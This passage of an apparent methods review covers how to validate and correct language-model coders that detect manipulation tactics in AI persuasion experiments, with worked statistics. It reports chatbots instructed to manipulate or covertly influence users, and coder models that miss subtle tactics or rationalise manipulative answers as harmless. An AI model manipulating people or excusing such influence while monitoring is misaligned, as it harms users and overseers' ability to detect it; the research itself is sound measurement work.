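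Agreement tends to be lower when coders rate how manipulative a whole conversation is. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained annotators rated 17 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. They chose the same number for six of them, and alpha was 0.61. The model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.57. In conversations where the persuader was supposed to manipulate, people rated its pursuit of a hidden incentive at 4.54 on average, while the model rated it at 2.17. Both averages were below 1.5 in the control conversations. The model's ratings therefore distinguished the two kinds of conversation, but using them alone would have made the persuaders' behavior seem much milder than it did to people.

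Yue and colleagues compared their model coder with people on 1,680 conversations. Some people gave total manipulation scores anywhere from 0 to 120, while the model's scores fell mostly between 20 and 40. They rescaled each person's scores and the model's to the same average and spread, and found a correlation of 0.459. They call this strong evidence that the model is reliable and cite an extremely small p-value.

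With 1,680 conversations, almost any correlation would have a small p-value, which shows only that the true correlation isn't zero. A correlation of 0.459 means the model's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the people's scores (0.459² ≈ 0.21). Like any correlation, it can't show whether a persuader's average score of 30 out of 150 should be 30, 15 or 60.

### Tests for replacing a human coder

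Baranski and colleagues propose a standard for deciding whether a model can replace research assistants. The model's labels must match the assistants' at least as closely as two independent sets of human labels match each other. The conclusions about how people's messages relate to their behaviour must also be the same whichever set of labels researchers use.

To apply the standard, they had new assistants recode the messages from three published experiments. The average kappa was 0.750 between the models and the new assistants, and 0.682 between the new assistants and the original coders. The second figure may have been lower because the original coders had worked from different instructions, so Baranski and colleagues also compared individual coders given the same materials. The average kappa was 0.681 for an assistant paired with a model and 0.668 for two assistants.

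The requirement about conclusions guards against models that merely imitate an assistant. In the team's simulation of this problem, the true effect of a message on behaviour was 15 percentage points. The typical estimate was about 12 points with the assistant's labels and fewer than 8 with the model's. Random labelling errors make a real relationship look weaker, so a researcher using the model's labels would be more likely to miss it. With the real data, all 12 relationships that Baranski and colleagues tested had the same direction with both sets of labels. Whether the result was statistically significant also matched in 10, using a lenient threshold of p < 0.1.

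Persuasion researchers will often find this requirement hard to apply. Baranski and colleagues chose experiments with published findings, so they could check whether the models' labels reproduced them. In a new experiment, nobody knows what the labels should show. Researchers could have people code a random subset and repeat the analysis on it, but a small subset may not give a clear answer, whether people or models label it.

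Models can also match human coders well on average but code a particular category badly. One category in a three-player bargaining game covered talk of two players splitting the money and leaving out the third. The assistants marked it in 40.0% of conversations and the models in 20.5%. The concept was central to the original study, and anyone who relied on the models' first attempt would have reported about half the assistants' rate. Across all the categories, the models' rates differed from the assistants' by an average of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points between the assistants and the original coders. Baranski and colleagues found no significant difference between these two averages (p = 0.44), but with only 16 categories, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

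An equivalence test deals with this problem by requiring positive evidence that any difference is small. Liu (2026), in *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used one to compare four models with two trained coders. The coders were Liu, who wrote the codebook, and a collaborator. They scored 200 speeches from the UK House of Commons on how well the speaker justified a position, showed respect for groups and dealt with counterarguments. The test uses this difference:

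δ = AC1(models, Liu) − AC1(collaborator, Liu)

AC1 measures agreement and is less sensitive than kappa to rare labels. The models count as a substitute for a human coder if the whole 95% confidence interval for δ lies between −0.10 and 0.10. The test is two-sided because Liu also regards unusually high agreement as suspicious. For instance, the models might have defaulted to one common score instead of scoring each speech on its content.

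| Code | Collaborator and Liu | Models and Liu | δ (95% interval) | Models and collaborator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.78 | 0.74 | −0.04 (−0.070 to −0.005) | 0.87 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 | −0.05 (−0.080 to −0.025) | 0.93 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 (−0.064 to 0.058) | 0.76 |

The models passed the equivalence test on all three codes, but on counterarguments they only had to match two human coders who disagreed badly with each other. Liu gave 47.5% of the speeches the top score for dealing with counterarguments, while the collaborator gave it to 1%. Under the same definition, Liu counted any substantive reply to an opposing view, but the collaborator required the speaker to name the view and rebut it. Liu blames the wording of the codebook, and accepts that passing the test doesn't make the models fit to code counterarguments on their own. More generally,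 an equivalence test can show that a model is as good as a second person, but this is of little use if the second person's labels aren't usable.

The result also depends on which person is the reference. If the collaborator had been the reference, δ for counterarguments would have been 0.76 − 0.48 = 0.28, and the models would have failed the test because they agreed with the collaborator too well. Liu had expected the models to be closer to the collaborator, since an author knows things about the codebook that aren't written in it, while the collaborator and the models had only the written codebook.

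The choice of measure matters almost as much. Liu had planned to use kappa but switched to AC1 because most speeches received the same score. Kappa between the two human coders was only 0.12 for justification, 0.25 for respect and 0.05 for counterarguments. There is a good case for using AC1 for respect, where about 90% of speeches got the middle score. But the AC1 of 0.94 for respect mostly shows that both coders recognized ordinary speeches, and it gives little reason to think that they or the models can find the few disrespectful ones.

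Another approach is to leave out one person at a time. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people and a model choose the more persuasive of two arguments, then compared how often the model and the omitted person each agreed with the remaining people. The model agreed with them at least as often as the omitted person did in 84.1% of comparisons.

This is fairer than another comparison from the same study, in which the model agreed with the majority of people 72.0% of the time while any two people agreed only 56.0% of the time. A majority vote varies less than one person's vote, so almost anyone will agree with it more often. On average, 65.2% of the people sided with the majority, which is a better benchmark for the model's 72.0%. However, alpha among the people was only 0.118, so the model was good at predicting the most popular choice on a question where people often disagreed. That may be enough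 for judging persuasiveness, where popular opinion is arguably what counts, but it isn't enough for coding tactics, because a majority of coders can misapply a definition.

### Who should set the reference labels

The best argument for using experts is that manipulation is a theoretical concept, and people who have studied it should be better at recognizing subtle cases. Outside experts also helped choose DeepMind's eight tactics, so it makes sense to have experts check whether the model applies them correctly. But expert time is expensive, so samples tend to be small. Experts may also rely on their own theories instead of the codebook's definition, and could then mark a model wrong for following that definition exactly.

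Trained coders are more likely to apply the codebook as written, and researchers can afford to have them label more messages. But they may come to agree on rules that aren't in the codebook. Their agreement will then be high, but another team using the same codebook may get different labels. This risk is greatest when the coders are also the authors, as in Salvi and colleagues' study. At least one coder should have had no part in writing the codebook, because that person's mistakes will show where the text is unclear.

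Laypeople are the most like the participants in persuasion experiments, so their opinion is probably the best evidence of whether a message comes across as pressure. They are less suitable for deciding whether a persuader used a tactic at all, because some tactics work without being noticed. In Salvi and colleagues' experiments, when the chatbot had open instructions to persuade, only 22.3% of participants said they had noticed any bias. Lay coders would surely do better, since these participants were choosing a book and had no definitions to apply. But reference labels based on what people notice unprompted would miss much of the influence researchers want to measure.

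For most tactic codes, it therefore seems best to have trained coders label the messages independently and to ask experts about any disagreements. Researchers should keep both the original labels and the experts' decisions. If four out of five coders see a guilt appeal in one message and two out of five see it in another, a single yes or no for each message doesn't show how many coders saw the appeal. With the separate labels, researchers can check whether the model marks a message more often when more people do. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the correlation between the model's choices and the share of people who preferred each argument was 0.493.

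Researchers could also investigate the disagreement between experts and laypeople in the DeepMind study by giving both groups the same borderline messages, asking them to explain their labels, and letting them discuss the cases where they differ. If the laypeople accept the experts' reasons, the codebook is probably missing a rule that would help the model too. If the groups still disagree, they mean different things by manipulation, and the researchers will have to choose which meaning to measure before they can say how accurate the model is.

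## Estimating how far labels overstate or understate manipulation

A reported rate of manipulation can be wrong by chance, or because the coder makes more mistakes in one direction than the other. Collecting more data helps only with the first problem. DeepMind's model coder marked 8.8% of messages as manipulative when persuaders had no instruction to manipulate. Nearly 1,200 participants discussed public policy with these persuaders for at least five turns each, so the figure comes from about 6,000 messages or more. The margin of error from chance is about 0.7 percentage points, or somewhat more because messages in the same conversation resemble each other. Ten times as many participants would cut it to about 0.2 points. But if the coder wrongly marks 4% of harmless messages, adding participants would not lower that error rate.

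Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a model that checked recommendations against a product catalogue made 8 false marks and 16 misses, but these 24 errors changed the rate by only 4 points. Errors cancel much less when a tactic is rare. If 5% of messages contain a guilt appeal, and a coder mislabels 5% of the messages with one and 5% of those without, the measured rate will be about 9.5%, nearly double the true rate.

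### Correcting a measured rate

Researchers can work backwards from the measured rate if they know how often the coder makes each kind of mistake. The coder's marks consist of the tactics it catches and the harmless messages it marks by mistake:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

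Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that label text, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the corrected rate with a confidence interval.

The formula works only if the coder flags messages that contain a tactic more often than messages that don't, a condition stated in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). If recall is only slightly above the false-positive rate, the denominator is close to zero, and small errors in either figure can change the estimate greatly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability.

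Low recall makes a measured rate hard to interpret even when false marks are rare. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the model coder caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure. At that recall, a measured rate of 10% could mean a true rate anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the exact recall and the number of false marks. A measured rate of zero would be almost no evidence about the true rate.

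### DeepMind's rates after correction

The DeepMind coder's accuracy, precision and recall on clear examples imply a false-positive rate of 4.6%. Out of every 1,000 examples, about 386 contained the tactic in question. The coder detected 362 of these and missed 24, and it falsely marked 28 of the remaining 614.

Under explicit steering, where the persuader had instructions to use specific tactics, the measured rate was 30.3%. The correction gives:

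steered: (30.3 − 4.6) / (93.8 − 4.6) = about 29%

unsteered: (8.8 − 4.6) / (93.8 − 4.6) = about 4.7%

The steered rate hardly changes, but the unsteered rate falls by almost half, so the ratio between them rises from 3.4 to 6.1. On these assumptions, about half of the coder's marks were false in the unsteered condition and about one in nine in the steered condition.

A second estimate of the false-positive rate comes from conversations without human participants. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play the participant, with instructions on how much the participant knew and how strongly to resist. The coder found tactics in 64.5% of the persuader's messages with explicit steering and 22.3% without. They also generated control dialogues, in which the model was instructed to help the simulated participant reach a decision instead of arguing for one side, and the rate in those was 1.9%.

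The false-positive rate was 1.9% if none of the control messages contained a tactic, because all of these marks were then false. It was lower if some did, so 1.9% is a rough ceiling for this kind of text. With that rate, the formula gives about 7.5% for the unsteered condition with real participants.

The next table adds an invented recall of 50%, because the coder did much worse on borderline messages than on clear ones.

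| False-positive rate and recall | Steered | Unsteered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.3% | 8.8% | 3.4 |
| 4.6% and 93.8% | 29% | 4.7% | 6.1 |
| 1.9% and 93.8% | 31% | 7.5% | 4.1 |
| 4.6% and 50% | 57% | 9.3% | 6.1 |
| 1.9% and 50% | 59% | 14% | 4.1 |

The ratio depends only on the false-positive rate, because recall scales both corrected rates by the same factor. The difference between the conditions depends mostly on recall, and is about 24 points in the second row and 45 in the last. A researcher therefore needs to know how often the coder marks harmless messages to claim that steering multiplied manipulation several times over, and how often it misses tactics to claim that steering added a certain number of points.

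These corrected rates are only illustrations, because the validation figures pool separate judgments of eight tactics, while the 8.8% is the share of messages with at least one tactic. If the coder falsely marked each tactic 4.6% of the time and its errors were independent, it would mark about 31% of harmless messages with at least one tactic. The measured rate was far lower, so the error rate from the clear examples can't apply to each tactic in ordinary messages.

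The 1.9%, by contrast, probably understates how often a coder falsely marks a persuader's harmless messages. A model helping someone decide has little need to dwell on dangers or blame anyone, so its messages give the coder few chances to make that mistake.

Some of the marked text in the control dialogues looks innocent. The tactic of making people doubt their environment was relatively more common there than in the persuasive dialogues. DeepMind's definition of it includes questioning the validity of information from institutions such as the news media. One of the study's American topics was whether the government should fund the public broadcasters NPR and PBS, which would be hard to discuss fairly without mentioning accusations of bias.

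Error rates can also vary a lot between kinds of text. In the study of recommendations, the same model coder miscoded 2% of films from MovieLens but 22% of products from Amazon. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to find overlapping comments in reviews of scientific papers, lists constant error rates as an assumption of its correction.

Small validation samples add uncertainty. Suppose the 4.6% came from 14 mistakes on 300 harmless examples. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be between 2.8% and 7.7%, and across that range the corrected unsteered rate falls from 6.6% to 1.3%. To include this uncertainty, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* randomly redrew both the papers and the coder's error rates 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and reported the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

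The corrected rate is sometimes negative, as it was for three of the four MovieLens rates in the study of recommendations. In that study, the estimate of how often the coder made one kind of mistake was based on only three examples. Researchers often replace a negative rate with zero, but it's better to report the negative value too, because it suggests that the estimated false-positive rate is too high for the text being coded.

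### What steering can and can't establish

Comparing steered and unsteered persuaders is a useful test because the researchers know what they changed. If the coder makes the same proportion of mistakes in both conditions, then:

difference in measured rates = (recall − false-positive rate) × difference in true rates

The true rates can't differ by more than 100 points, so a measured difference of 21.5 points means recall exceeds the false-positive rate by at least 21.5 points. In the synthetic dialogues, this minimum is higher, at 62.6 points, which is the difference between the measured rates with explicit steering and in the control dialogues. A coder that guessed, or that marked messages for reasons unrelated to the instructions, could not produce that difference.

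We can infer much less about the level of manipulation from the gap. Every row of the table above is consistent with the same two measured rates, although the implied steered rate ranges from 29% to 59%. A coder that misses half of all tactics will still find more of them when a persuader is told to use them.

Steering can also change how often the coder makes mistakes. A persuader told to appeal to fear and guilt may write more emotionally throughout, including in messages that contain neither tactic. If the coder falsely marks 10% of harmless messages in the steered condition and 2% in the other, with a recall of 90% in both, the corrected rates are about 25% and 7.7%. The difference between conditions shrinks from 21.5 points to about 18. A difference between two ordinary prompts could disappear, because it is smaller to begin with.

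Researchers can avoid assuming equal error rates by correcting each condition separately, but they then need enough human labels in each. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for two conditions in an evaluation of interactive language models. After correction, the difference could be anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points, so the data couldn't show which condition had the higher rate. The study also counted how many labels would have to change to bring each difference to zero. For one comparison, seven out of 600 were enough. Readers could easily apply this check to any persuasion study that reports its counts.

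### Tactics that coders mark too often or too rarely

An overall rate can hide large overcounts of some tactics and large undercounts of others. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, measured both kinds of error for ten ways a chatbot might covertly influence people. They had two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer 400 prompts for each behaviour, with hidden instructions that induced it in about half the answers. Other models then judged whether each answer showed the behaviour, using a description of that behaviour alone.

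GPT-5.4 was the newest of these coders. The table leaves out two categories, excessive refusals and insecure code, because they have little to do with persuasion. The last column applies GPT-5.4's error rates to a set of messages in which 10% truly contain the tactic.

| Tactic | Missed | Falsely marked | Measured rate when the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | 53% | 0% | 4.7% |
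| Mirroring the user's beliefs | 45% | 0% | 5.5% |
| Unjustified authority | 6% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Invented consensus | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Political slant | 4% | 1% | 10.1% |
| Emotional manipulation | 6% | 8% | 16.3% |
| Commercial steering | 51% | 18% | 20.7% |
| Disinformation | 8% | 23% | 29.9% |

GPT-5.4 caught nearly all the emotional manipulation but also marked some harmless answers, so it would overstate the rate when emotional manipulation is rare. It missed many cases of vagueness and mirroring, so it would understate how common they are. These tactics rarely involve a telltale phrase, and a single evasive or agreeable answer can look like ordinary caution or politeness. If a persuader used emotional manipulation and vagueness equally often, emotional manipulation would appear more than three times as common in GPT-5.4's labels. A ranking of a persuader's most-used tactics could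 therefore partly reflect how easily the coder detects each one.

A coder can both miss a tactic and flag it where it is absent, as GPT-5.4 did with commercial steering. It missed half of the cases, but if 10% of messages contained the tactic, it would still report a rate of about 20%. If half of the messages contained it, GPT-5.4 would report only about 33%. Whether a coder overstates or understates a tactic therefore depends partly on how common the tactic is, so describing the coder as strict or lenient isn't enough.

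Switching to a different coding model can also change which tactics are undercounted. GPT-4.1 missed 16% of the emotional manipulation and 20% of the mirroring, while GPT-5.4 missed 6% and 45%. A research team that switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 halfway through a series of experiments might wrongly conclude that persuaders had started using more emotional manipulation and less mirroring.

Srivastav and colleagues also read the written reasoning of another coder, Qwen QwQ-32B, and found that it often came up with reasons to treat manipulative answers as harmless. This suggests that some misses come from charitable interpretation rather than from overlooking the relevant words. Implied pressure would be especially easy to excuse this way because it nearly always has an innocent reading.

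These error rates are probably lower than those for real persuasion transcripts, because the induced tactics were overt and each appeared in a single answer. But some of the coders' apparent mistakes may be correct labels. The reference labels record whether the hidden instructions induced the behaviour, and human annotators checked only a tenth of the answers. Small models get facts wrong without being told to, so a coder could reasonably have marked some of the answers labelled clean as disinformation.

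The bookshop study of Salvi and colleagues points in a similar direction, though on only 75 book descriptions. Their published precision and recall allow the counts to be worked out:

| Code | Marked by both researchers | Marked by all three models | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active hedging | 22 | 29 | 22 |
| Positive amplification | 13 | 16 | 13 |
| Embellishment | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative embellishment | 3 | 2 | 2 |

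Although all three models had to agree, they marked too many descriptions for emphatic praise and for discouraging caveats, which coders can recognise from the wording. They marked too few for unverifiable claims about a book's reception, which coders have to check against the catalogue.

Some of the models' extra hedging labels may come from the strict human standard. The two researchers disagreed about hedging in six descriptions, and the reference labels treat all six as having none, so a researcher may also have marked hedging in up to six of the seven extra cases. Disagreement can't explain the three descriptions where the models found positive amplification, or exaggerated praise, and neither researcher did, because the researchers agreed on every description for that tactic.

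### Combining model labels with a random human-coded sample

Researchers can have people code a random sample of the experiment's own messages and use those codes to correct the model's labels on the rest, instead of borrowing error rates from a validation set. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes two families of methods that do this: prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, and design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced the same year. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the underlying idea to survey statisticians of the 1980s and 1990s, who combined a small random sample with predictions for the whole population.

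*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a general version of the prediction-powered estimator, which in words is:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (model's rate in all messages − model's rate in the sample)

Suppose the model marks 8.8% of 6,000 messages as manipulative, and people code a random 500 of them. In that sample, people mark 36 messages (7.2%) and the model marks 50 (10%), with 27 in common. The model's rate is higher in the sample than overall, so the sample probably contains slightly more manipulation than the full set. The human rate should therefore be lowered a little, by an amount that depends on *λ*.

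| *λ* | Calculation | Corrected rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human labels only) | 7.2 + 0 × (8.8 − 10) | 7.2% | ± 2.3 points |
| 0.5 | 7.2 + 0.5 × (8.8 − 10) | 6.6% | ± 1.8 points |
| 1 | 7.2 + 1 × (8.8 − 10) | 6.0% | ± 2.3 points |

The original method sets *λ* to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the value that gives the smallest margin of error, which is about 0.5 here. Without the model, people would have to code about 750 messages to get the same precision, so the model's 6,000 labels replace about 250 human ones. With *λ* at 1, the model's labels would not reduce the number of messages people have to code. A model that agreed with people more often would save them much more work.

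The correction removes the model's bias whatever its size or direction, so researchers don't need to know the recall or the false-positive rate. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the model's rate in a random sample and its rate in the full set estimate the same quantity, so any bias affects both and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Replacing the model's labels with human ones for the 500 messages that people had read would correct only a twelfth of the data and move the rate from 8.8% to about 8.6%. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) lists this kind of replacement among the common approaches and warns that it can leave bias behind.

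Design-based supervised learning instead corrects each message's label. In its simplest form:

corrected label = model's label + (human label − model's label) / probability of selection

The second part of the corrected label applies only to messages that people coded. If 500 of 6,000 messages are selected at random, each has a 1/12 chance of being coded by a person. If that person finds a guilt appeal that the model missed, the corrected label is 0 + 12 = 12, because the message stands for itself and eleven others like it that nobody checked. If the model marked a guilt appeal that the person doesn't find, the corrected label is 1 − 12 = −11. These values make no sense for individual messages, but the average corrected label across all 6,000 is an unbiased estimate of the rate. Researchers can also use the corrected labels in a regression, where treating the model's labels as correct can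 bias the results.

Messages can have different probabilities of selection. In this example, it works better to spend most of the human effort on messages that the model didn't mark. Suppose people code 125 of the 528 marked messages and 375 of the 5,472 unmarked ones. They confirm 68 of the first group and find 8 missed tactics in the second. Scaling these up gives about 287 + 117 = 404 messages, or 6.7% of the total, with a margin of about 1.5 points. Coding more of the unmarked messages helps because each missed tactic found there represents about 15 in the full set.

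Both methods depend on how researchers choose the sample. According to *Large Language Model Hacking*, design-based supervised learning stays valid however biased the model is, as long as researchers know each message's probability of selection and that probability is never zero or close to zero. DeepMind's challenge set doesn't meet this condition because it held only messages that an earlier coder had marked. The sample must also come from the messages under study. A team that compares two persuaders needs human labels for both, because a correction calculated for one may not suit the other.

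The methods also treat the human labels as correct, so the corrected rate is an estimate of what the human coders would have found. In the DeepMind study, experts and laypeople barely agreed about borderline messages, so the corrected rate could depend heavily on which group did the coding. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the method to human labels that contain errors, but the extension won't help if the two groups mean different things by manipulation.

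The main requirement is human time. At the pace of the student assistants in the economics study by Baranski and colleagues, three people coding 500 messages in each of two conditions would need about 56 hours and cost more than $800. Persuaders' messages are often longer than the exchanges in that study, so coding them may take longer. The team would need four times as many human labels to halve the margin of error. *Beyond Hard Labels* found that keeping the model's probability for each label, instead of a plain yes or no, can make better use of the human labels.

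Measuring rare tactics still requires people to read many messages. If they read 375 messages in which the model marked no threat and find none that it missed, up to about 0.8% of all such messages could still contain one. If the model marks threats in only 0.2% of messages, the true rate could be several times higher.

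## Experiments that change the wording of the coding prompt

Researchers can correct a model's labels with a human-coded sample to estimate what people would have found using the same codebook. But if the codebook had defined guilt or fear slightly differently, both the people and the model might have reported different rates. To measure how much the results depend on the wording, researchers can have the same model code the same transcripts several times, changing only the coding prompt. They then compare the labels message by message and check whether conclusions such as "one persuader used more pressure than another" still hold.

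Some changes to a prompt should alter the labels, while others shouldn't.

| What changes | Example | Should the labels change? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | An appeal to fear must exaggerate, or needn't | Yes |
| Threshold word | The message "clearly" or "may" apply pressure | Yes, for borderline messages |
| Labelled examples | Blatant guilt appeals, or subtle ones | Only where the definition leaves room for doubt |
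| Answer format | Yes or no, or a strength from 0 to 3 | Not if the cut-off on the scale matches the definition |
| "Unsure" option | Offered or not | Only for borderline messages |
| Tactics per request | One at a time, or all eight together | No |
| Order of tactics | Guilt first or last | No |

Researchers who add an "unsure" option also have to decide how to count those answers. If a model marks a tactic as present in 10 of 100 messages and is unsure about another 10, the rate is 10% if unsure counts as absent, 20% if it counts as present, and about 11% if the researchers drop those messages.

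### Two definitions of an appeal to fear

Suppose the persuader in Marlow Bay is arguing for the congestion charge again, and the hospital really did admit 121 children with asthma last year. Under a broad definition, which suits a study of what persuaders talk about, a message appeals to fear if it presents a possible harm as a reason to agree. A narrow definition, which suits a study of manipulation, adds that the message must clearly exaggerate how likely or serious the harm is.

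| Message | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| "The hospital admitted 121 children with asthma last year, and exhaust fumes make attacks worse." | Yes | No |
| "Picture your daughter in a hospital bed, fighting for breath. 121 children here were admitted last year." | Yes | No |
| "If the charge fails, every child in this town will have asthma by the age of ten." | Yes | Yes |
| "The charge would pay for twelve new buses." | No | No |
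| Rate | 75% | 25% |

The figure in the second message is correct, but the image may make the danger seem more likely than it is. If the narrow definition used "may exaggerate" instead of "clearly exaggerates", a careful coder could mark this message too, and the rate would be 50%.

Changing the definition can also reverse a comparison between persuaders. Suppose one persuader gives accurate warnings in six of its ten messages and never exaggerates, while another exaggerates in three of ten and gives no other warnings. The first has the higher rate under the broad definition (60% versus 30%) and the lower rate under the narrow one (0% versus 30%).

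A more accurate model wouldn't settle which definition to use. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compared four codebooks that political scientists use to find protests in news reports. One requires at least three participants and excludes violence by the protesters, while another has no minimum size and includes violence. A sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows could be a protest in one dataset and not in the other, with no coding error in either. The paper also ran simulations in which the codebook left out part of what the researcher meant by a protest. Neither better models nor corrections such as prediction-powered inference removed the resulting bias, because even experts who follow an incomplete definition perfectly will produce the wrong labels.

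### Evidence from persuasion and bargaining

Very few published experiments vary the coding prompt on AI persuasion transcripts, but definitions differ between studies. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) uses a prompt that defines manipulation as using language to influence someone "for the manipulator's benefit". DeepMind's definition instead depends on whether the influence bypasses reasoning. A chatbot that shames a participant into supporting a congestion charge gains nothing from it, so a coder that applies the definitions literally could label the message manipulative under DeepMind's definition but not under the other. Researchers would have to test both definitions on the same transcripts to learn how much this matters. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that assessing covert manipulation "inherently involves subjective interpretation", which is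 a good reason to try more than one wording.

The closest evidence comes from Baranski and colleagues, who tried four prompts on their bargaining chats. The results below are for talk of leaving out the third player, which the models had originally marked about half as often as the assistants did.

| Prompt | Share of conversations marked | Kappa with student assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.5% | 0.46 |
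| With added examples that all three assistants had coded alike | 16.9% | 0.42 |
| Rewritten by the model before coding | 20.6% | 0.49 |
| With explanations of the players' shorthand | 43.1% | 0.76 |

The assistants marked 40.0%. Clear examples didn't help, probably because the models struggled with phrases like "50-50 me you?", which those examples didn't explain. The rates for the other three categories in the game changed by less than 5 percentage points under every prompt.

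The new prompt also lowered the p-value for the link between voters' talk of such deals and the deals actually happening from 0.100 to 0.043, so a researcher using the usual 0.05 threshold would have reported a finding only with the new prompt. The kappa of 0.76 is probably somewhat too high, because Baranski and colleagues wrote the explanations after reading conversations that the assistants and models had coded differently, then scored the new prompt on the same dataset. AI persuaders usually write in full sentences, so shorthand should cause less trouble in their transcripts, but implied pressure may cause more.

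### Whether models follow the definition or the name

Language models learn the usual meanings of "fear" and "guilt" before they see a codebook, and they may apply those meanings instead of the written definitions. A model that did this would mark accurate warnings as appeals to fear even if the codebook counted only exaggerated warnings.

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) describes several tests of whether models follow a codebook. One test added a rule to the codebook that a category doesn't apply if the text mentions an elephant, and added a sentence supporting elephants to the text. A model that follows the codebook should drop the label only when both the rule and the elephant are present. The two small open models tested, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, did poorly. In another comparison, Mistral-7B coded political violence better from category names alone than from names with definitions.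 Persuasion researchers could adapt the elephant test, for instance by adding a rule that a guilt appeal doesn't count if the message mentions a tram.

A harsher test gives each definition the name of a different category. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tried ten such reassignments on each of three sets of political texts. For each text, they checked whether Mistral-7B used the name now attached to the right definition or the category's original name.

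| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original name | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 67% |

Llama-3.3-70B, which is about ten times larger, followed the new definition for about a quarter of the texts in the first two sets and for none in the third. This test was smaller and used only one arrangement. Training the smaller models on human-labelled texts made them more accurate with the normal codebook, but mostly made them rely more on the original names.

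The test is somewhat unfair, since a person who found a march defined under the heading "rally" in a codebook might reasonably assume a misprint. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) avoids this problem by reversing the criteria. The researchers took 1,000 conversations about health and changed each criterion to its opposite, so a model that followed the criteria would have reversed every verdict. The model reversed only 16.8% of its verdicts for one set of responses and 32.2% for another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been poor, although the researchers also checked them by hand.

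Newer models can respond strongly to wording when it sets a concrete requirement. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude models grade reports on the security of computer systems using checklists of yes/no questions, and a report had to pass every check. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 95.8% of the correct reports when a person wrote the checks but only 4.2% when another Claude model wrote them, mainly because the model-written checks required things the task did not, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Using a different Claude model as the grader changed the rates by only a few percentage points.

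The two sets of results are compatible. A model can detect that a report lacks a recommendation and still apply the ordinary meaning of "fear" when a definition departs from it. The models also differ a lot in capability, and results from the small ones in the codebook tests may be weak evidence about a leading model of late 2026. It still makes sense to choose names that match the definitions, so "exaggerated threat" is a safer name for the narrow code than "appeal to fear". A meaningless name such as "LABEL_1" is less attractive, because the models in *Codebook LLMs* did worse with such names.

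Adding conditions to a definition can make the coder miss more of the cases that meet it. Suppose a guilt appeal has to meet five conditions, and the coder recognises each one 90% of the time when it is present. If the errors are independent, the coder will find only 59% of guilt appeals (0.9⁵).

Labelled examples can influence a model more than the definitions do. When Mishra and colleagues reassigned all the definitions but kept the original labels on the examples, Mistral-7B's F1 score against the new definitions was about 0.02. After they relabelled the examples to match, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. A team that narrows its definition of fear therefore needs to check its examples too, because one leftover example of an accurate warning marked "yes" could undo much of the change.

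### Changes that shouldn't matter

He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, reversed the order of the entries in a codebook for news events without changing any names or definitions. This changed an average of 21.2% of the labels assigned by four small open models. Accuracy only went from 0.619 to 0.625, because the new errors and the new correct labels nearly cancelled out. A study that reports only overall rates could be largely unaffected, but one that links tactics to individual participants' attitudes would have substantially different data. The models had to choose one of 15 categories for each text, so asking for a separate yes or no on each tactic might give more stable labels.

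Asking about each tactic separately can lead a model to apply a label too broadly, because the prompt leaves out the other labels. Halterman and Keith suspect that a model asked only about assassinations would include drone strikes, which have their own category in the full codebook. Similarly, a model asked only about "social conformity pressure" might apply that label to a neutral report of an opinion poll. In preliminary tests, Halterman and Keith found no gain in accuracy from separate questions.

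Models' ratings are also sensitive to how the scale is numbered. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on a scale while keeping the description of each level, then converted the scores back. The baseline was the agreement between two identical runs of the same model. In all 35 combinations of model and test set, the reversed scale's scores agreed with the original scores no better than a repeat run's did, and often worse.

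The cut-off can matter far more than the numbering. Asgari and colleagues had Sonnet score reports from 1 to 5. Of the reports with a missing finding, 95.8% passed with a cut-off of 3, 58.3% with a cut-off of 4, and none with a cut-off of 5. Studies that score the strength of a tactic should report the rate at each possible cut-off, so that readers can see whether a comparison depends on the cut-off.

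### Repeated runs and new versions

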